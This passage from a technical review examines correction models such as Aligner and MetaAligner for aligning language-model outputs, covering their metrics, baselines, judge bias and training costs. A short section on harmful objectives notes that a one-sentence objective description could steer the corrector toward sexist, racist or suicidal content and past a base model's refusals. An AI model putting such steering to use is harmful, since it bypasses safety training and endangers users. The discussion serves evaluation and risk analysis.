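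Dropping the tied examples lowers performance by about 3.5 points on both datasets, although they make up 24% of the examples in UltraFeedback and only 6% in HH-RLHF. If the stage helped only by adding data, one would expect a larger drop on UltraFeedback.

Yang and colleagues compared MetaAligner with an Aligner trained only on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels. The Aligner matched MetaAligner on helpfulness (81.9% against 82.0%) but was 13 points behind on humour. This shows the value of training on several objectives, but not how much the descriptions of those objectives contribute. An experiment that kept all the pairs and removed the descriptions would have tested that more directly. Yang and colleagues also did not test a corrector trained without the contrasting stage, but that would have been less useful because the corrector would never have practised improving an answer.

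### Lists and weights

A MetaAligner user chooses objectives by listing their descriptions, and can include objectives that were not in the training data, such as brevity or fairness.

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), described earlier, instead sets the balance between objectives numerically, by training on a weighted sum of rewards. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) points out that each set of weights needs its own training run and its own copy of the model. Serving many balances this way is therefore impractical for large models.

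Weights do preserve the size of each difference, however. Suppose a user wants answers that are mostly safe and slightly funny, and expresses this as 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for humour. The Kolkata answer then scores

0.8 × 2.15 + 0.2 × 0.43 = 1.806,

and the Thailand answer scores

0.8 × 2.17 + 0.2 × 0.29 = 1.794.

Harmlessness has four times the weight of humor, but the funnier answer still wins narrowly because it is only slightly less harmless. This result seems to be what the user asked for.

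MetaAligner has no examples of trading one quality for another. In its contrasting data, harmlessness and humour are listed together only when the target answer beats the draft on both. The corrector learns to look for changes that improve every listed quality, but not how much of one to give up for another. If a draft can become funnier only by becoming slightly less safe, the list doesn't specify whether to make that change, and the corrector's choice will depend on what it learned from the training data.

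A user can put a balance such as "mostly safe, slightly funny" into words, but for now there's little reason to trust the corrector to deliver it. The user might write, for example, "Humour: the response may include one light remark if the subject allows it". Every description in MetaAligner's training data is a flat requirement, and every label records only better, worse or equal, so nothing in that training teaches the corrector to respond to degrees. The corrector's starting checkpoint may well have learned what "slightly" means from the large amount of ordinary text it was trained on, but Yang and colleagues report no test of such wording.

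Equal weights need not give the objectives equal influence, because different scoring models use different scales. In the HH-RLHF training data, the highest scores were 4.19 for harmlessness, 3.03 for helpfulness and 1.58 for humour. When Yang and colleagues trained a MORLHF model with equal weights, it scored only 51.2% on helpfulness, well below the other methods they compared. They blame the choice of weights and say MetaAligner has the advantage of not needing any. Doing without weights is convenient, but the corrector still has to make trade-offs, and the user has less control over them.

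Lee and colleagues combine the two approaches by writing the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. During training, the software draws a set of weights, the model answers, and the reward is the weighted sum of the answer's scores on the objectives. The same answer can earn different rewards under different percentages, so training encourages the model to take them into account. Their method trains the answering model, but the same reward could in principle train a corrector.

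Their results also suggest that a model must be trained on the balances that users will request. When training sampled mostly even weights, the model produced a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, but the range between humour and helpfulness collapsed. Sampling more extreme weights restored it. Which balances are difficult depends on the objectives, so Lee and colleagues made training shift towards the weights on which the model is currently doing worst.

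Users may not know which weights to choose. Two methods produce them automatically, though neither corrects drafts. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes a small adapter that is trained on the scores of answers people preferred and then infers suitable weights from each prompt. *Meta-Aligner* (2026), a different method from Yang and colleagues' MetaAligner, also uses a small network to produce weights.

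### Does the corrector follow the list?

Yang and colleagues tested whether MetaAligner follows the descriptions of the objectives or improves every draft in the same general way. They had the 7B corrector revise Llama2-70B-Chat's drafts for 1,200 UltraFeedback questions in five ways: once for each of the four objectives alone and once for all four together. GPT-4 then scored the drafts and the corrections from 0 to 10 on each objective. The researchers repeated the test with drafts by Gemma-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

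Listing only instruction following in the description gave the best scores for instruction following, so the description appears to have some effect. It also raised the scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness well above those of the drafts. Listing all four objectives gave balanced results, and scored about as well on honesty as listing honesty alone. Yang and colleagues found that the full list helped less as the base model became stronger, while single objectives gave steadier improvements. They suggest that a corrector with a single objective avoids conflicts between objectives.

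They interpret the improvements on unlisted objectives as a sign that the objectives are connected, which is plausible, since an answer that ignores the question can hardly be helpful. A corrector whose revisions depended little on the list would also produce much the same pattern, as would a judge whose general impression of an answer influenced all four of its scores. They report the results as curves of the score distributions, without a table of averages, so it is hard to tell how much of each improvement was specific to the listed objective.

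The improvements weaken the concern that the corrector sacrifices any objective left off the list, since it apparently didn't do so with these four. But the four overlap a lot, and truthfulness and honesty are close to synonyms. A harder test would be to list only humour for the HH-RLHF corrector and measure harmlessness, but Yang and colleagues ran their objective-by-objective test only on UltraFeedback.

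A corrector can follow objectives in its prompt to some extent without special training. Ji and colleagues trained Aligner with a fixed instruction, then added prompts that told it to prioritise empathy, helpfulness or harmlessness. They call this "Instruct-Aligner". The table shows the net improvement over the same corrector without the added prompt.

| Base model | Empathy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
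|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +17.7% | +21.7% | +0.2% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | +21.8% | +14.0% | +2.1% |

Training on one instruction evidently didn't stop the corrector from following others. The effect on harmlessness was very small, perhaps because there was little left to improve, since both base models are already cautious and most of Aligner's training corrections remove harm. Ji and colleagues do not report whether asking for more empathy made the answers less helpful, so the test shows that a prompt can steer the corrector, but not that it can do so without side effects.

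Yang and colleagues gave MetaAligner's prompts to Llama2-70B-Chat and had that model revise its own drafts without further training. The trained 7B corrector did better on six of the seven objectives. On humour, it beat the reference answers 88% of the time, compared with 69% for Llama2-70B-Chat. Training on lists of objectives therefore seems to help, although a fairer comparison would use a prompted Aligner of the same size as MetaAligner, trained on the same pairs.

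### Numerical targets, personal histories and written rules

*Multi-Attribute Constraint Satisfaction via Language Model Rewriting* (2024) instead gives the rewriting model a numerical target for each attribute, along with the draft's current score. One rewrite may not reach every target, so the software keeps a queue of attempts, ranks them by how well they meet all the targets together, and has the model continue from the most promising one. This would let a user ask for a particular level of humour, provided that an automatic scorer can measure humour reliably. The Kolkata example suggests that the scorer is the weak point.

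People often find it difficult to describe what they like, so *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (Hao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses examples instead. Its corrector reads the question, the base model's draft and several passages that a search tool selects from the user's past writing or choices. The corrector first trains on rewrites by GPT-4.1-mini, which come with written reasoning that links features of the user's history to particular changes. It then trains with reinforcement learning, while the number of passages increases from two to six. Hao and colleagues report that this works better than putting the user's history into the base model's prompt. They attribute the difference to the base model otherwise having to get the content right and match the user's style at the same time.

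A user's preferences may be irrelevant to the question. Someone who likes cricket, for example, does not want it mentioned in an answer about tax. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) prompts a second copy of the base model, without further training, to decide which of the user's stated preferences are relevant and revise the draft to fit them. If none are relevant, the copy returns the draft unchanged. MetaAligner is not trained to make this decision. The target answer improves on every objective listed in its contrasting prompts, so its training has no examples of a listed objective that it should ignore.

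Written rules can be more precise than either objectives or preferences. In *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026), code checks the draft against a set of rules and sends up to ten violations back to the model, each with the text of the rule and a short extract as evidence. The model is instructed to fix these and change nothing else. According to the paper, this instruction is essential to making correction "monotone", meaning that each revision fixes at least one violation without introducing new ones. But an instruction can't guarantee that, so the revised answer has to be checked again to be sure. The method also needs rules that code can check, such as a word limit, which rules out qualities like cheerfulness.

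*P-Aligner* (2025) trains a small model to rewrite the user's question before the base model answers it. The training data are rewritten questions chosen with the help of written principles. Rewriting can clear up an ambiguous request, but the small model cannot repair a bad answer because it does not receive the answer.

### Harmful objectives

MetaAligner's ability to follow unfamiliar objectives also lets people give it harmful ones. Yang and colleagues warn that people could easily misuse the descriptions of objectives to push answers towards sexism, racism or suicidal thoughts, but they don't report how well this works. They restrict the release to research and ask people to use it responsibly, but describe no technical barrier to misuse.

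Ji and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger with Aligner's data, which someone could use to train a harmful assistant. Misusing MetaAligner is easier because it takes one sentence rather than a training run. The corrector also acts after the base model, so the base model's safety training cannot prevent it from revising a careful refusal.

The risk depends on who controls the list of objectives. A company that runs the corrector on its own servers could offer customers a fixed menu of objectives and add harmlessness to every request. But the corrector may not follow these instructions, so the company would still need to check the final correction for harm. Someone who downloads the corrector's weights can remove all of these controls.

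## How much do corrected answers improve, and compared with what?

Most published scores for Aligner and MetaAligner come from asking GPT-4 to pick the better of two answers to a question. But the two teams give it different pairs to compare, so a 20% improvement for one corrector does not mean the same as a 20% improvement for the other.

### The two measures

Ji and colleagues compare each correction directly with its draft. They count the comparisons that the correction wins (N_w), loses (N_l) and ties (N_e), and calculate the net win rate:

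ω = (N_w − N_l) / (N_w + N_l + N_e) × 100%.

A score of 100% means that every correction beat its draft, and 0% means that wins and losses were equal.

According to the paper, Aligner-7B raises GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5%. This figure is the percentage of comparisons the corrected answers won minus the percentage they lost, averaged over two sets of 700 questions. On one such set, it corresponds to about 122 more wins than losses, which could mean 411 wins, 289 losses and no ties, or 261 wins, 139 losses and 300 ties. In the first case, the judge preferred the original answer 41% of the time. The figure doesn't measure how much better the winning answers were, so it does not mean that the answers became 17.5% more helpful.

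Yang and colleagues use GPT-4 to compare first the draft and then the correction with the reference answer supplied with the dataset. The win-rate gain is the share of corrections that beat the reference minus the share of drafts that do. If 105 of 300 drafts and 180 of 300 corrections beat it, the gain is 60% − 35% = 25 percentage points. Ties count toward the total number of comparisons but not as wins, so a draft as good as the reference scores the same as a much worse one.

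The win-rate gain depends on how good the reference is. If a corrector improved every draft but the reference was so good that no correction beat it, the net win rate would be 100% and the win-rate gain would be zero. The gain would also be zero if the reference were so poor that every draft already beat it.

Uncorrected drafts from Llama2-7B-Chat beat the HH-RLHF references 52 to 62% of the time, depending on the objective, but beat the UltraFeedback references only 12 to 19% of the time. These figures are the final win rates minus the gains from correction. A corrector therefore has far more room to raise the win rate on UltraFeedback.

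### Aligner's two figures for helpfulness

Ji and colleagues tested three sizes of Aligner on 11 base models, ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4 and Claude 2. They used five sets of questions:

- Empathetic Dialogue has messages from people in an emotional state, such as anger or pride.
- DialogSum asks for summaries of conversations.
- BeaverTails and HarmfulQA contain questions about harmful subjects, and the team used 700 from each.
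- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

The table shows the net win rate averaged over the 11 base models.

| Question set and quality | Aligner-2B | Aligner-7B | Aligner-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogue, empathy | 66.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| DialogSum, quality of summaries | 36.4% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 17.0% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
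| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | 18.8% | 16.1% | 17.9% |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 19.7% | 21.2% | 24.5% |
| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 23.4% | 26.4% | 27.4% |
| TruthfulQA, honesty | 4.5% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

The paper gives two very different figures for how much Aligner-7B improves helpfulness. In the abstract it is 68.9%, the average of the empathy and summary scores (82.5% and 55.2%). In the results section it is 21.9%, the average of the helpfulness scores on the two sets of harmful questions (27.6% and 16.1%). The paper doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4's improvement also differs because of the test sets used. It is 17.5% in the introduction, based on the harmful questions, and 17.0% in the conclusion, based on the emotional messages and summaries.

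The abstract is the more misleading of the two because it reports gains of 68.9% in helpfulness and 23.8% in harmlessness as if both were measured on the same answers. The harmlessness gain was measured only on answers to the harmful questions, where helpfulness rose by only 21.9%.

Aligner's empathy score of 82.5% may also partly reflect training on similar messages. Ji and colleagues took 4,300 emotional messages for training and 1,300 for testing, but do not explain how they used the training messages. Most of the base models presumably had no comparable training in comforting people.

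The 21.9% average depends a good deal on Claude 2, which improved by 58.4% on BeaverTails and 69.4% on HarmfulQA. Without Claude 2, the average falls to 17.6%. The averages also mix models whose drafts were in Aligner's training set (six of the 11) with models whose drafts were not.

The paper gives no margins of error. With 700 questions and few ties, chance can move a net win rate by about seven points in either direction. An average over 11 models is more precise, but many scores for single models are too small to distinguish from zero. Of the 231 scores behind the table, 224 are positive, so the overall effect is clearly positive.

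Ordinary questions are a better test of helpfulness than questions about how to hurt someone. The most useful result on ordinary questions is from AlpacaEval, a public test of 805 questions in which a judge model compares each answer with a reference from GPT-4. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for judge models' tendency to choose longer answers. Aligner-2B raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 55.0% to 58.3%, just above the 57.5% of the newer GPT-4 Omni. This 3.3-point gain is about as large as the chance error in a single score, though the comparison between GPT-4 Turbo's two scores is somewhat more precise because both use the same questions.

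Someone with spare computing power could also run a larger base model instead of adding a corrector. Ji and colleagues found that Llama2-7B-Chat with Aligner-7B, 14 billion parameters in total, gave better answers than Llama2-13B-Chat. Llama2-13B-Chat with Aligner-13B did slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat, which is almost three times as large as the two combined. Both comparisons used the harmful questions that Aligner's training emphasised, so Aligner may compare less well on other questions.

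### MetaAligner's gains

Yang and colleagues tested three sizes of MetaAligner on ten base models: three versions of Llama2-Chat, two of Gemma, three of Vicuna, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. The corrector's prompt listed all the dataset's objectives, and GPT-4 judged the answers on each objective separately. The figures below are the published gains in percentage points, averaged over base models and objectives.

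| Corrector | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | IMHI (mental health) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAligner-1.1B | +11.3 | +9.7 | +14.4 |
| MetaAligner-7B | +21.7 | +31.8 | +25.8 |
| MetaAligner-13B | +23.0 | +41.8 | +32.3 |

Only one of the 300 figures is negative. The size of the corrector matters much more here than it did for Aligner, especially on UltraFeedback, where the largest corrector gains four times as much as the smallest. UltraFeedback's questions probably need a more capable corrector, since they include professional subjects such as programming and history, while HH-RLHF consists of everyday conversations. The weaker drafts on UltraFeedback may also explain part of the difference, but the smallest corrector had just as much room to improve them as the largest.

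The base models in both papers date from 2023 and 2024. Current models are much stronger and have had far more safety training, so neither paper's averages predict how much a corrector would improve their answers.

### Compared with retraining the base model

An unchanged draft is an easy opponent. Developers who can train the base model need to know whether correction does better than training.

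Yang and colleagues compared retraining with correction on Llama2-7B-Chat. They retrained the model with multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), multi-objective DPO (MODPO), and SFT with the desired reward scores in the prompt. They also trained an Aligner on one objective per dataset. The table shows how often the resulting answers beat the reference, averaged over the objectives. The first row is MetaAligner's final scores minus its gains.

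| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat, unchanged | 56.6% | 15.9% |
| MORLHF | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| MODPO | 69.0% | 34.1% |
| SFT with reward scores | 72.7% | 31.5% |
| Aligner-7B | 74.7% | 43.2% |
| MetaAligner-1.1B | 71.5% | 28.3% |
| MetaAligner-7B | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| MetaAligner-13B | 82.7% | 61.8% |

Correctors with at least 7 billion parameters beat all three retraining methods, and by a wide margin on UltraFeedback. But each of these correctors and the base model together have at least 14 billion parameters, while a retrained model has 7 billion. MetaAligner-1.1B is a closer match in size, with 8 billion parameters including the base model. It beats two of the three retraining methods on HH-RLHF and loses to all three on UltraFeedback. In this comparison, correction has a clear advantage only when the corrector is at least about as large as the base model.

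The retrained models may also have been weak baselines. MORLHF's 51.2% for helpfulness on HH-RLHF, mentioned earlier, is below the unchanged model's 55%, so its training probably went wrong somewhere. The SFT method had a different disadvantage. At test time, its prompt specified the highest score in the training data on all three objectives at once, a combination that few if any training answers can have achieved. The model therefore had to extrapolate, while MetaAligner received instructions much like those in its training.

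Ji and colleagues ran their own comparison with Alpaca-7B as the base model. They trained Aligner on a dataset, retrained Alpaca-7B on the same data, and had the judge compare the corrected answers with the retrained model's. As described earlier, Aligner had a clear lead in helpfulness over the model retrained with SFT, but almost none in harmlessness. The table shows Aligner's net win rate against the models retrained with RLHF and DPO.

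| Training data | Helpfulness, against RLHF | Harmlessness, against RLHF | Helpfulness, against DPO | Harmlessness, against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner's correction triples | +24.4% | +21.9% | +49.1% | +0.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +8.7% | +8.8% | +33.3% | +27.0% |
| HH-RLHF | +9.6% | +3.4% | +5.6% | +30.9% |
| UltraFeedback | +25.5% | +13.1% | +27.2% | +6.1% |

Aligner is ahead in every cell, though some leads are within chance error. The authors attribute its lead to the retrained models becoming evasive, or adding useful information while failing to detect that a request was dangerous. The last three rows are more informative because they use datasets of ordinary preference pairs, and so show that Aligner's advantage doesn't depend on specially written corrections.

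As in the SFT comparison, Aligner was built from a newer checkpoint than Alpaca-7B was, which gives it knowledge and fluency that retraining on 50,000 examples could not give the older model. A fairer test would retrain a base model built from the same checkpoint as Aligner. Yang and colleagues come closer, since Llama2-Chat was both their base model and, according to their training details, the starting checkpoint of the 7B corrector. Their results still favour correction, but the systems compared differ in total size, as just described.

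### Compared with asking the model to revise its own answer

A user who cannot retrain the base model can ask it to improve its own draft, which requires no corrector or training. Ji and colleagues tried two versions of this. One used prompts from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its answers according to written principles, without its training stage. In the other, self-critique, the model identified faults in its answer before rewriting it. The scores are net win rates over the original drafts.

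| Base model | Quality | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | +20.0% | +26.6% | +17.5% |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | +9.7% | +15.3% | +26.9% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Helpfulness | +20.0% | +30.1% | +36.6% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Harmlessness | +24.1% | +14.4% | +58.9% |
| Beaver-7B | Helpfulness | +5.0% | +12.8% | +15.4% |
| Beaver-7B | Harmlessness | +7.7% | −11.6% | +9.0% |
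| Llama2-13B-Chat | Helpfulness | −0.5% | +15.0% | +17.8% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Harmlessness | +27.4% | +11.1% | +19.5% |

The paper concludes that Aligner surpasses both forms of self-revision, and it has the best score in six of the eight rows. GPT-4, the only strong model in the table, is an important exception. With both prompts, its answers became more helpful when it revised them itself than when Aligner corrected them. Aligner was still better at making GPT-4's answers harmless.

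A plausible reason is that adding useful content takes knowledge, and GPT-4 has far more of it than a 7B corrector, while harmlessness depends more on having learned a particular standard. If so, self-revision should have become harder to outperform as base models improved. It makes sense for a developer with a current model to try self-revision before training a corrector.

Yang and colleagues compared MetaAligner with self-revision on drafts from Llama2-70B-Chat. On UltraFeedback, the unchanged drafts beat the reference answers 37.3% of the time, averaged over the four objectives. Self-revision, which needs only a prompt, raised this to 57.8%, and MetaAligner-7B raised it to 63.9%, so self-revision achieved about three-quarters of MetaAligner's improvement. (The published average for self-revision is 55.05%, but the four published scores average 57.8%.) On HH-RLHF, self-revision achieved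 only a third of MetaAligner's improvement. It raised the average from 67.5% to 74.1%, while MetaAligner raised it to 87.6%.

### Compared with taking more samples

Best-of-N sampling generates N answers to the same question and keeps the one rated best, usually by a reward model. It works with any base model and is hard to beat when the reward model is good. With a useless reward model, it is the same as picking an answer at random.

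Ji and colleagues compared Aligner with best-of-5 and best-of-10 on their eight open base models. They also tested beam search, in which the software extends several partial answers at once and keeps those that the model gives the highest probability. Aligner did better than all three methods on average in every category.

| Quality and question set | Against best-of-5 | Against best-of-10 | Against beam search |
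|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, Empathetic Dialogue | +68.7% | +71.5% | +72.6% |
| Helpfulness, BeaverTails | +12.0% | +12.3% | +24.0% |
| Harmlessness, BeaverTails | +13.1% | +14.5% | +19.9% |
| Honesty, TruthfulQA | +19.8% | +21.6% | +17.8% |

The paper never explains how the team chose the best sample, and the scores suggest that the selection did little to improve the answers. Aligner's lead grows slightly as N increases in all seven categories the team measured, including the three left out of the table. It should shrink, because the best of ten answers should be at least as good as the best of five. Aligner's average lead in honesty, measured on TruthfulQA, was between 5 and 8% against plain drafts from the same eight models, depending on the corrector's size. Against best-of-5 it was almost 20%, so the selected answers seem to have been less truthful than an ordinary draft.

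We can therefore learn very little from these results about how correction compares with well-run best-of-N. Beam search is also a weak baseline, because it searches for probable answers, which are not necessarily helpful or harmless.

### How reliable is GPT-4 as a judge?

GPT-4 also wrote the largest share of the corrections in Aligner's training data, so it was judging a model trained partly on its own output. MetaAligner has a similar problem, because GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for UltraFeedback and GPT-4-Turbo wrote a quarter of the answers to the mental-health questions. A judge model may rate text that resembles its own more highly, or miss the same errors as a corrector it helped to train.

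The instructions to the judge can also exaggerate small differences. Ji and colleagues told it to avoid ties where it could and to "make as many determinations as possible that they are not equal". Suppose that 300 of 700 corrections are practically as good as their drafts. If the judge calls them ties, they add nothing to the score. If it must choose, and a slight bias towards Aligner's style leads it to pick the correction 60% of the time, they produce 180 wins and 120 losses, which adds 8.6 points. Yang and colleagues let their judge declare ties freely. They also shuffled the order of the two answers, in case the judge favoured the first one. Ji and colleagues do not mention doing this.

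The helpfulness prompt instructs GPT-4 to disregard safety, so a full answer to a harmful request should count as helpful. Aligner often replaces such answers with advice to do something else, as it did with Alpaca-7B's list of ways to hurt someone. Yet it scored +34.9% for helpfulness on Alpaca-7B's BeaverTails answers. Some of these corrections may have been more useful, but GPT-4 may also have had difficulty disregarding safety when it compared the answers.

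Length is another possible source of bias. Ji and colleagues published the average length of answers before and after correction, without stating the unit.

| Base model | Draft | Correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 26 | 90 | +239% |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 128 | +61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68 | 92 | +35% |
| Alpaca-7B | 67 | 66 | −1% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 269 | 202 | −25% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 286 | 210 | −26% |

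Aligner's corrections were longer than the drafts for four of the 11 models and shorter for the other seven, so added length does not explain all of the improvement. Alpaca-7B's answers stayed the same length and still improved by more than 30% in helpfulness on both sets of harmful questions. Length may still explain some of the largest gains. Claude 2's answers more than tripled in length and had the biggest gains in helpfulness on both sets. The three Llama2-Chat models, whose answers became about a quarter shorter, gained only 8% on average.

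Claude 2's drafts were so short that many were probably bare refusals, which almost any explanation would improve. Such improvements can be small. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for legal brothels in Tokyo that admit foreigners, and the base model, GPT-4, replied in one sentence that it couldn't help. Aligner-13B's correction was a longer refusal that suggested joining a community group instead. A judge could reasonably call this more helpful, though it still doesn't answer the user's question.

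The best evidence that GPT-4 is a reliable judge is a blind test in which people compared answers from four base models with Aligner-2B's corrections. Their scores were close to GPT-4's.

| Base model | Helpfulness, GPT-4 / people | Harmlessness, GPT-4 / people | Honesty, GPT-4 / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.5% / 14.0% | 29.2% / 25.4% | 0.9% / 1.1% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 21.3% / 23.4% | 7.2% / 6.3% | 10.4% / 9.4% |
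| Alpaca-7B | 22.6% / 23.5% | 65.3% / 62.2% | 11.3% / 11.5% |
| Beaver-7B | 7.8% / 6.8% | 7.6% / 8.1% | 6.4% / 7.8% |

The human and GPT-4 ratings differ by at most 3.8 points, and the human ratings are higher in seven of the 12 cases, so Aligner's improvements are unlikely to be just an artifact of using GPT-4 as the judge. But the human check covers only the smallest corrector. It also leaves out empathy, where Aligner's scores are highest, and Claude 2, whose answers changed most in length. Yang and colleagues report no human check of MetaAligner's test results.

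With Vicuna-33B as the base model, Aligner-7B's net win rate for helpfulness was +51.0% on BeaverTails and −1.0% on HarmfulQA. Both sets contain harmful questions, and the gap is about five times what chance would normally produce. The paper doesn't discuss it. Aligner-2B scored about 25% on both sets, which matches Aligner-7B's average across the two. The gap between Aligner-7B's scores suggests caution in reading any single result, even when averages agree.

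### Tests by other teams

Aligner and MetaAligner did much worse when other researchers used them as baselines for their own methods. *DiffPO* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer correction model and compares it with these two and several other methods on versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The comparison uses AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories that GPT-4 marks out of ten. A reward model, ArmoRM, also scores the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers to questions from HH-RLHF. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

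| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.78 | 36.8% | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| DPO | 6.90 | 47.2% | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Best-of-4 | 6.89 | 45.1% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Aligner | 4.82 | 32.5% | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| MetaAligner | 4.50 | 20.8% | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| DiffPO-9B | 7.40 | 55.8% | 0.72 | 0.98 |

Aligner made the answers slightly more harmless, left helpfulness on HH-RLHF unchanged, and lowered scores on the two general tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. MetaAligner lowered all four scores. The general test scores also fell for the other three base models. Best-of-4, with ArmoRM choosing the answer, easily beat both correctors on the general tests, which supports the suspicion that Ji and colleagues used a poor version of best-of-N.

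These results are hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Aligner-7B improved the MT-Bench answers of all 11 base models, by 14.4% on average. Llama-3-8B is better than most of those models, but that can't fully explain the discrepancy, because Aligner-7B also improved GPT-4's answers. Ji and colleagues compared each correction with its draft, while Chen and colleagues had each answer marked separately. Even with separate marking, corrections that are usually better than their drafts should not score two marks out of ten lower.

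The length limit may have played a part. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues stopped the base model after 256 tokens, so many drafts would have ended mid-sentence. With a limit of 512 tokens, the unchanged base model's MT-Bench score rose from 6.78 to 7.87. Their corrector had trained on answers cut or padded to 256 tokens, while Aligner and MetaAligner had trained on complete ones. MT-Bench also includes a follow-up to each question, and Ji and colleagues say Aligner still needs to improve at multi-turn conversations.

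DiffPO-9B also revises finished drafts, so its success is evidence for correction in general. It raised GPT-4o's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval from 53.6% to 58.9%, a larger gain than Aligner's on GPT-4 Turbo. But DiffPO-9B is a larger model and started from a newer checkpoint, Gemma-2-9B, that had already been trained to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also chose its training answers with ArmoRM, the reward model that produced its helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so those scores deserve less weight than the other two.

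*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) compares a method that adjusts the choice of tokens with an Aligner of the same size. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, both from 2024, and the small models had 1 to 3 billion parameters. The paper reports that Aligner consistently did worse, repeating itself and losing track of long texts, especially at 1 billion parameters. It attributes this to overfitting and to the small model having to write the whole answer on its own. *Stream Aligner* (2025), whose method corrects an answer sentence by sentence, also reports better overall performance than Aligner.

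All three papers present a rival method, and researchers tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with. The same applies to the comparisons with RLHF, DPO and best-of-N in the two original papers, so the favourable and unfavourable results for Aligner and MetaAligner should both be given somewhat less weight. A test by a team with no method of its own would be stronger evidence than any of these comparisons.

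## What does a correction model cost to train and to run?

Training a small corrector takes far less memory than retraining a large base model, and one corrector can serve several base models. But the corrector has to read and rewrite every answer, a step that a retrained model doesn't need. After enough answers, running the corrector costs more than it saved on training.

### Memory for training

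Ji and colleagues say that aligning a 70B model with DPO takes 11.25 times the resources of training Aligner-7B, and that aligning it with RLHF takes 22.5 times. For a 7B model, the ratios are 1.125 and 2.25. They don't show the calculation, and say only that the models in RLHF are all the same size and that a method called ZeRO-3 splits the trainable ones across GPUs, the processors used for training. The ratios follow exactly from a common rule of thumb for memory, so the reconstruction below is probably how they reached them.

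Each trained parameter usually takes 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (which determines how the weight changes), and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its weight. Aligner trains a single model, and DPO adds a frozen copy of the starting model. RLHF trains the language model and a critic, which predicts rewards, and also uses a frozen reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model.

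| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Bytes per parameter | Total memory | Ratio to Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner-7B | 1 | 0 | 16 | 112 GB | 1 |
| DPO on a 70B model | 1 | 1 | 18 | 1,260 GB | 11.25 |
| RLHF on a 70B model | 2 | 2 | 36 | 2,520 GB | 22.5 |

At equal size, the ratios are 18/16 = 1.125 and 36/16 = 2.25. The larger figures come from comparing a 70B model with a 7B corrector, which has a tenth as many parameters. The totals exclude the memory used by the training text. The four GPUs that Yang and colleagues used for MetaAligner have 320 GB in total, which is enough for the corrector but not for either of the other two methods.

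These ratios compare memory, not training time, and they depend on how the developer sets up the training. The reward model and critic in RLHF can be much smaller than the language model, in which case RLHF needs little more memory than DPO. Developers can also freeze the 70B model and train a small set of added parameters. The frozen weights take 140 GB, not much more than full training of a 7B corrector. Training the corrector the same way would take about 14 GB, still about a tenth as much, but the 70B model would now fit on those four GPUs.

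### GPU hours

A corrector's training examples are longer than those for ordinary fine-tuning, because each contains a draft as well as a target answer. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* shows the effect for its own method, which also processes two answers per example and which it rates as about as efficient to train as Aligner. Training a 1B module takes a quarter of the computation of fine-tuning an 8B model, although the module is an eighth of the size. (The paper also claims a 13.33-fold saving over DPO, but its own units give 10.67.)

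Yang and colleagues measured training in GPU hours, totaled for each method across all its training datasets. The retrained model was Llama2-7B-Chat.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| MORLHF | 1,892.3 |
| MODPO | 405.9 |
| SFT with reward scores | 247.3 |
| Aligner-7B | 236.8 |
| MetaAligner-1.1B | 120.5 |
| MetaAligner-7B | 242.7 |
| MetaAligner-13B | 403.4 |

The MetaAligner abstract reports saving "up to 93.63%" of GPU hours, a figure that compares the smallest corrector with MORLHF, the alternative that uses the most GPU hours. MetaAligner-7B uses 87% fewer GPU hours than MORLHF and 40% fewer than MODPO. It uses only 2% fewer than SFT, which is unsurprising because both methods are supervised fine-tuning of a 7B model. MetaAligner-13B took 63% longer than SFT.

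The 1.1B corrector has about a sixth of the parameters of the 7B corrector but still took half as many hours to train, even though its training examples had a lower length limit.

For a single 7B base model, then, training a corrector of the same size saves almost no GPU hours over the alternative that needs the fewest. The savings come from reusing the corrector. Fine-tuning ten 7B models would take about 2,470 GPU hours, while training one MetaAligner-7B takes 243 hours however many base models it serves, provided it improves their answers. Comparing it with MORLHF overstates the savings from reuse, because MORLHF's 1,892 hours include training seven reward models that a developer could use again for the next base model.

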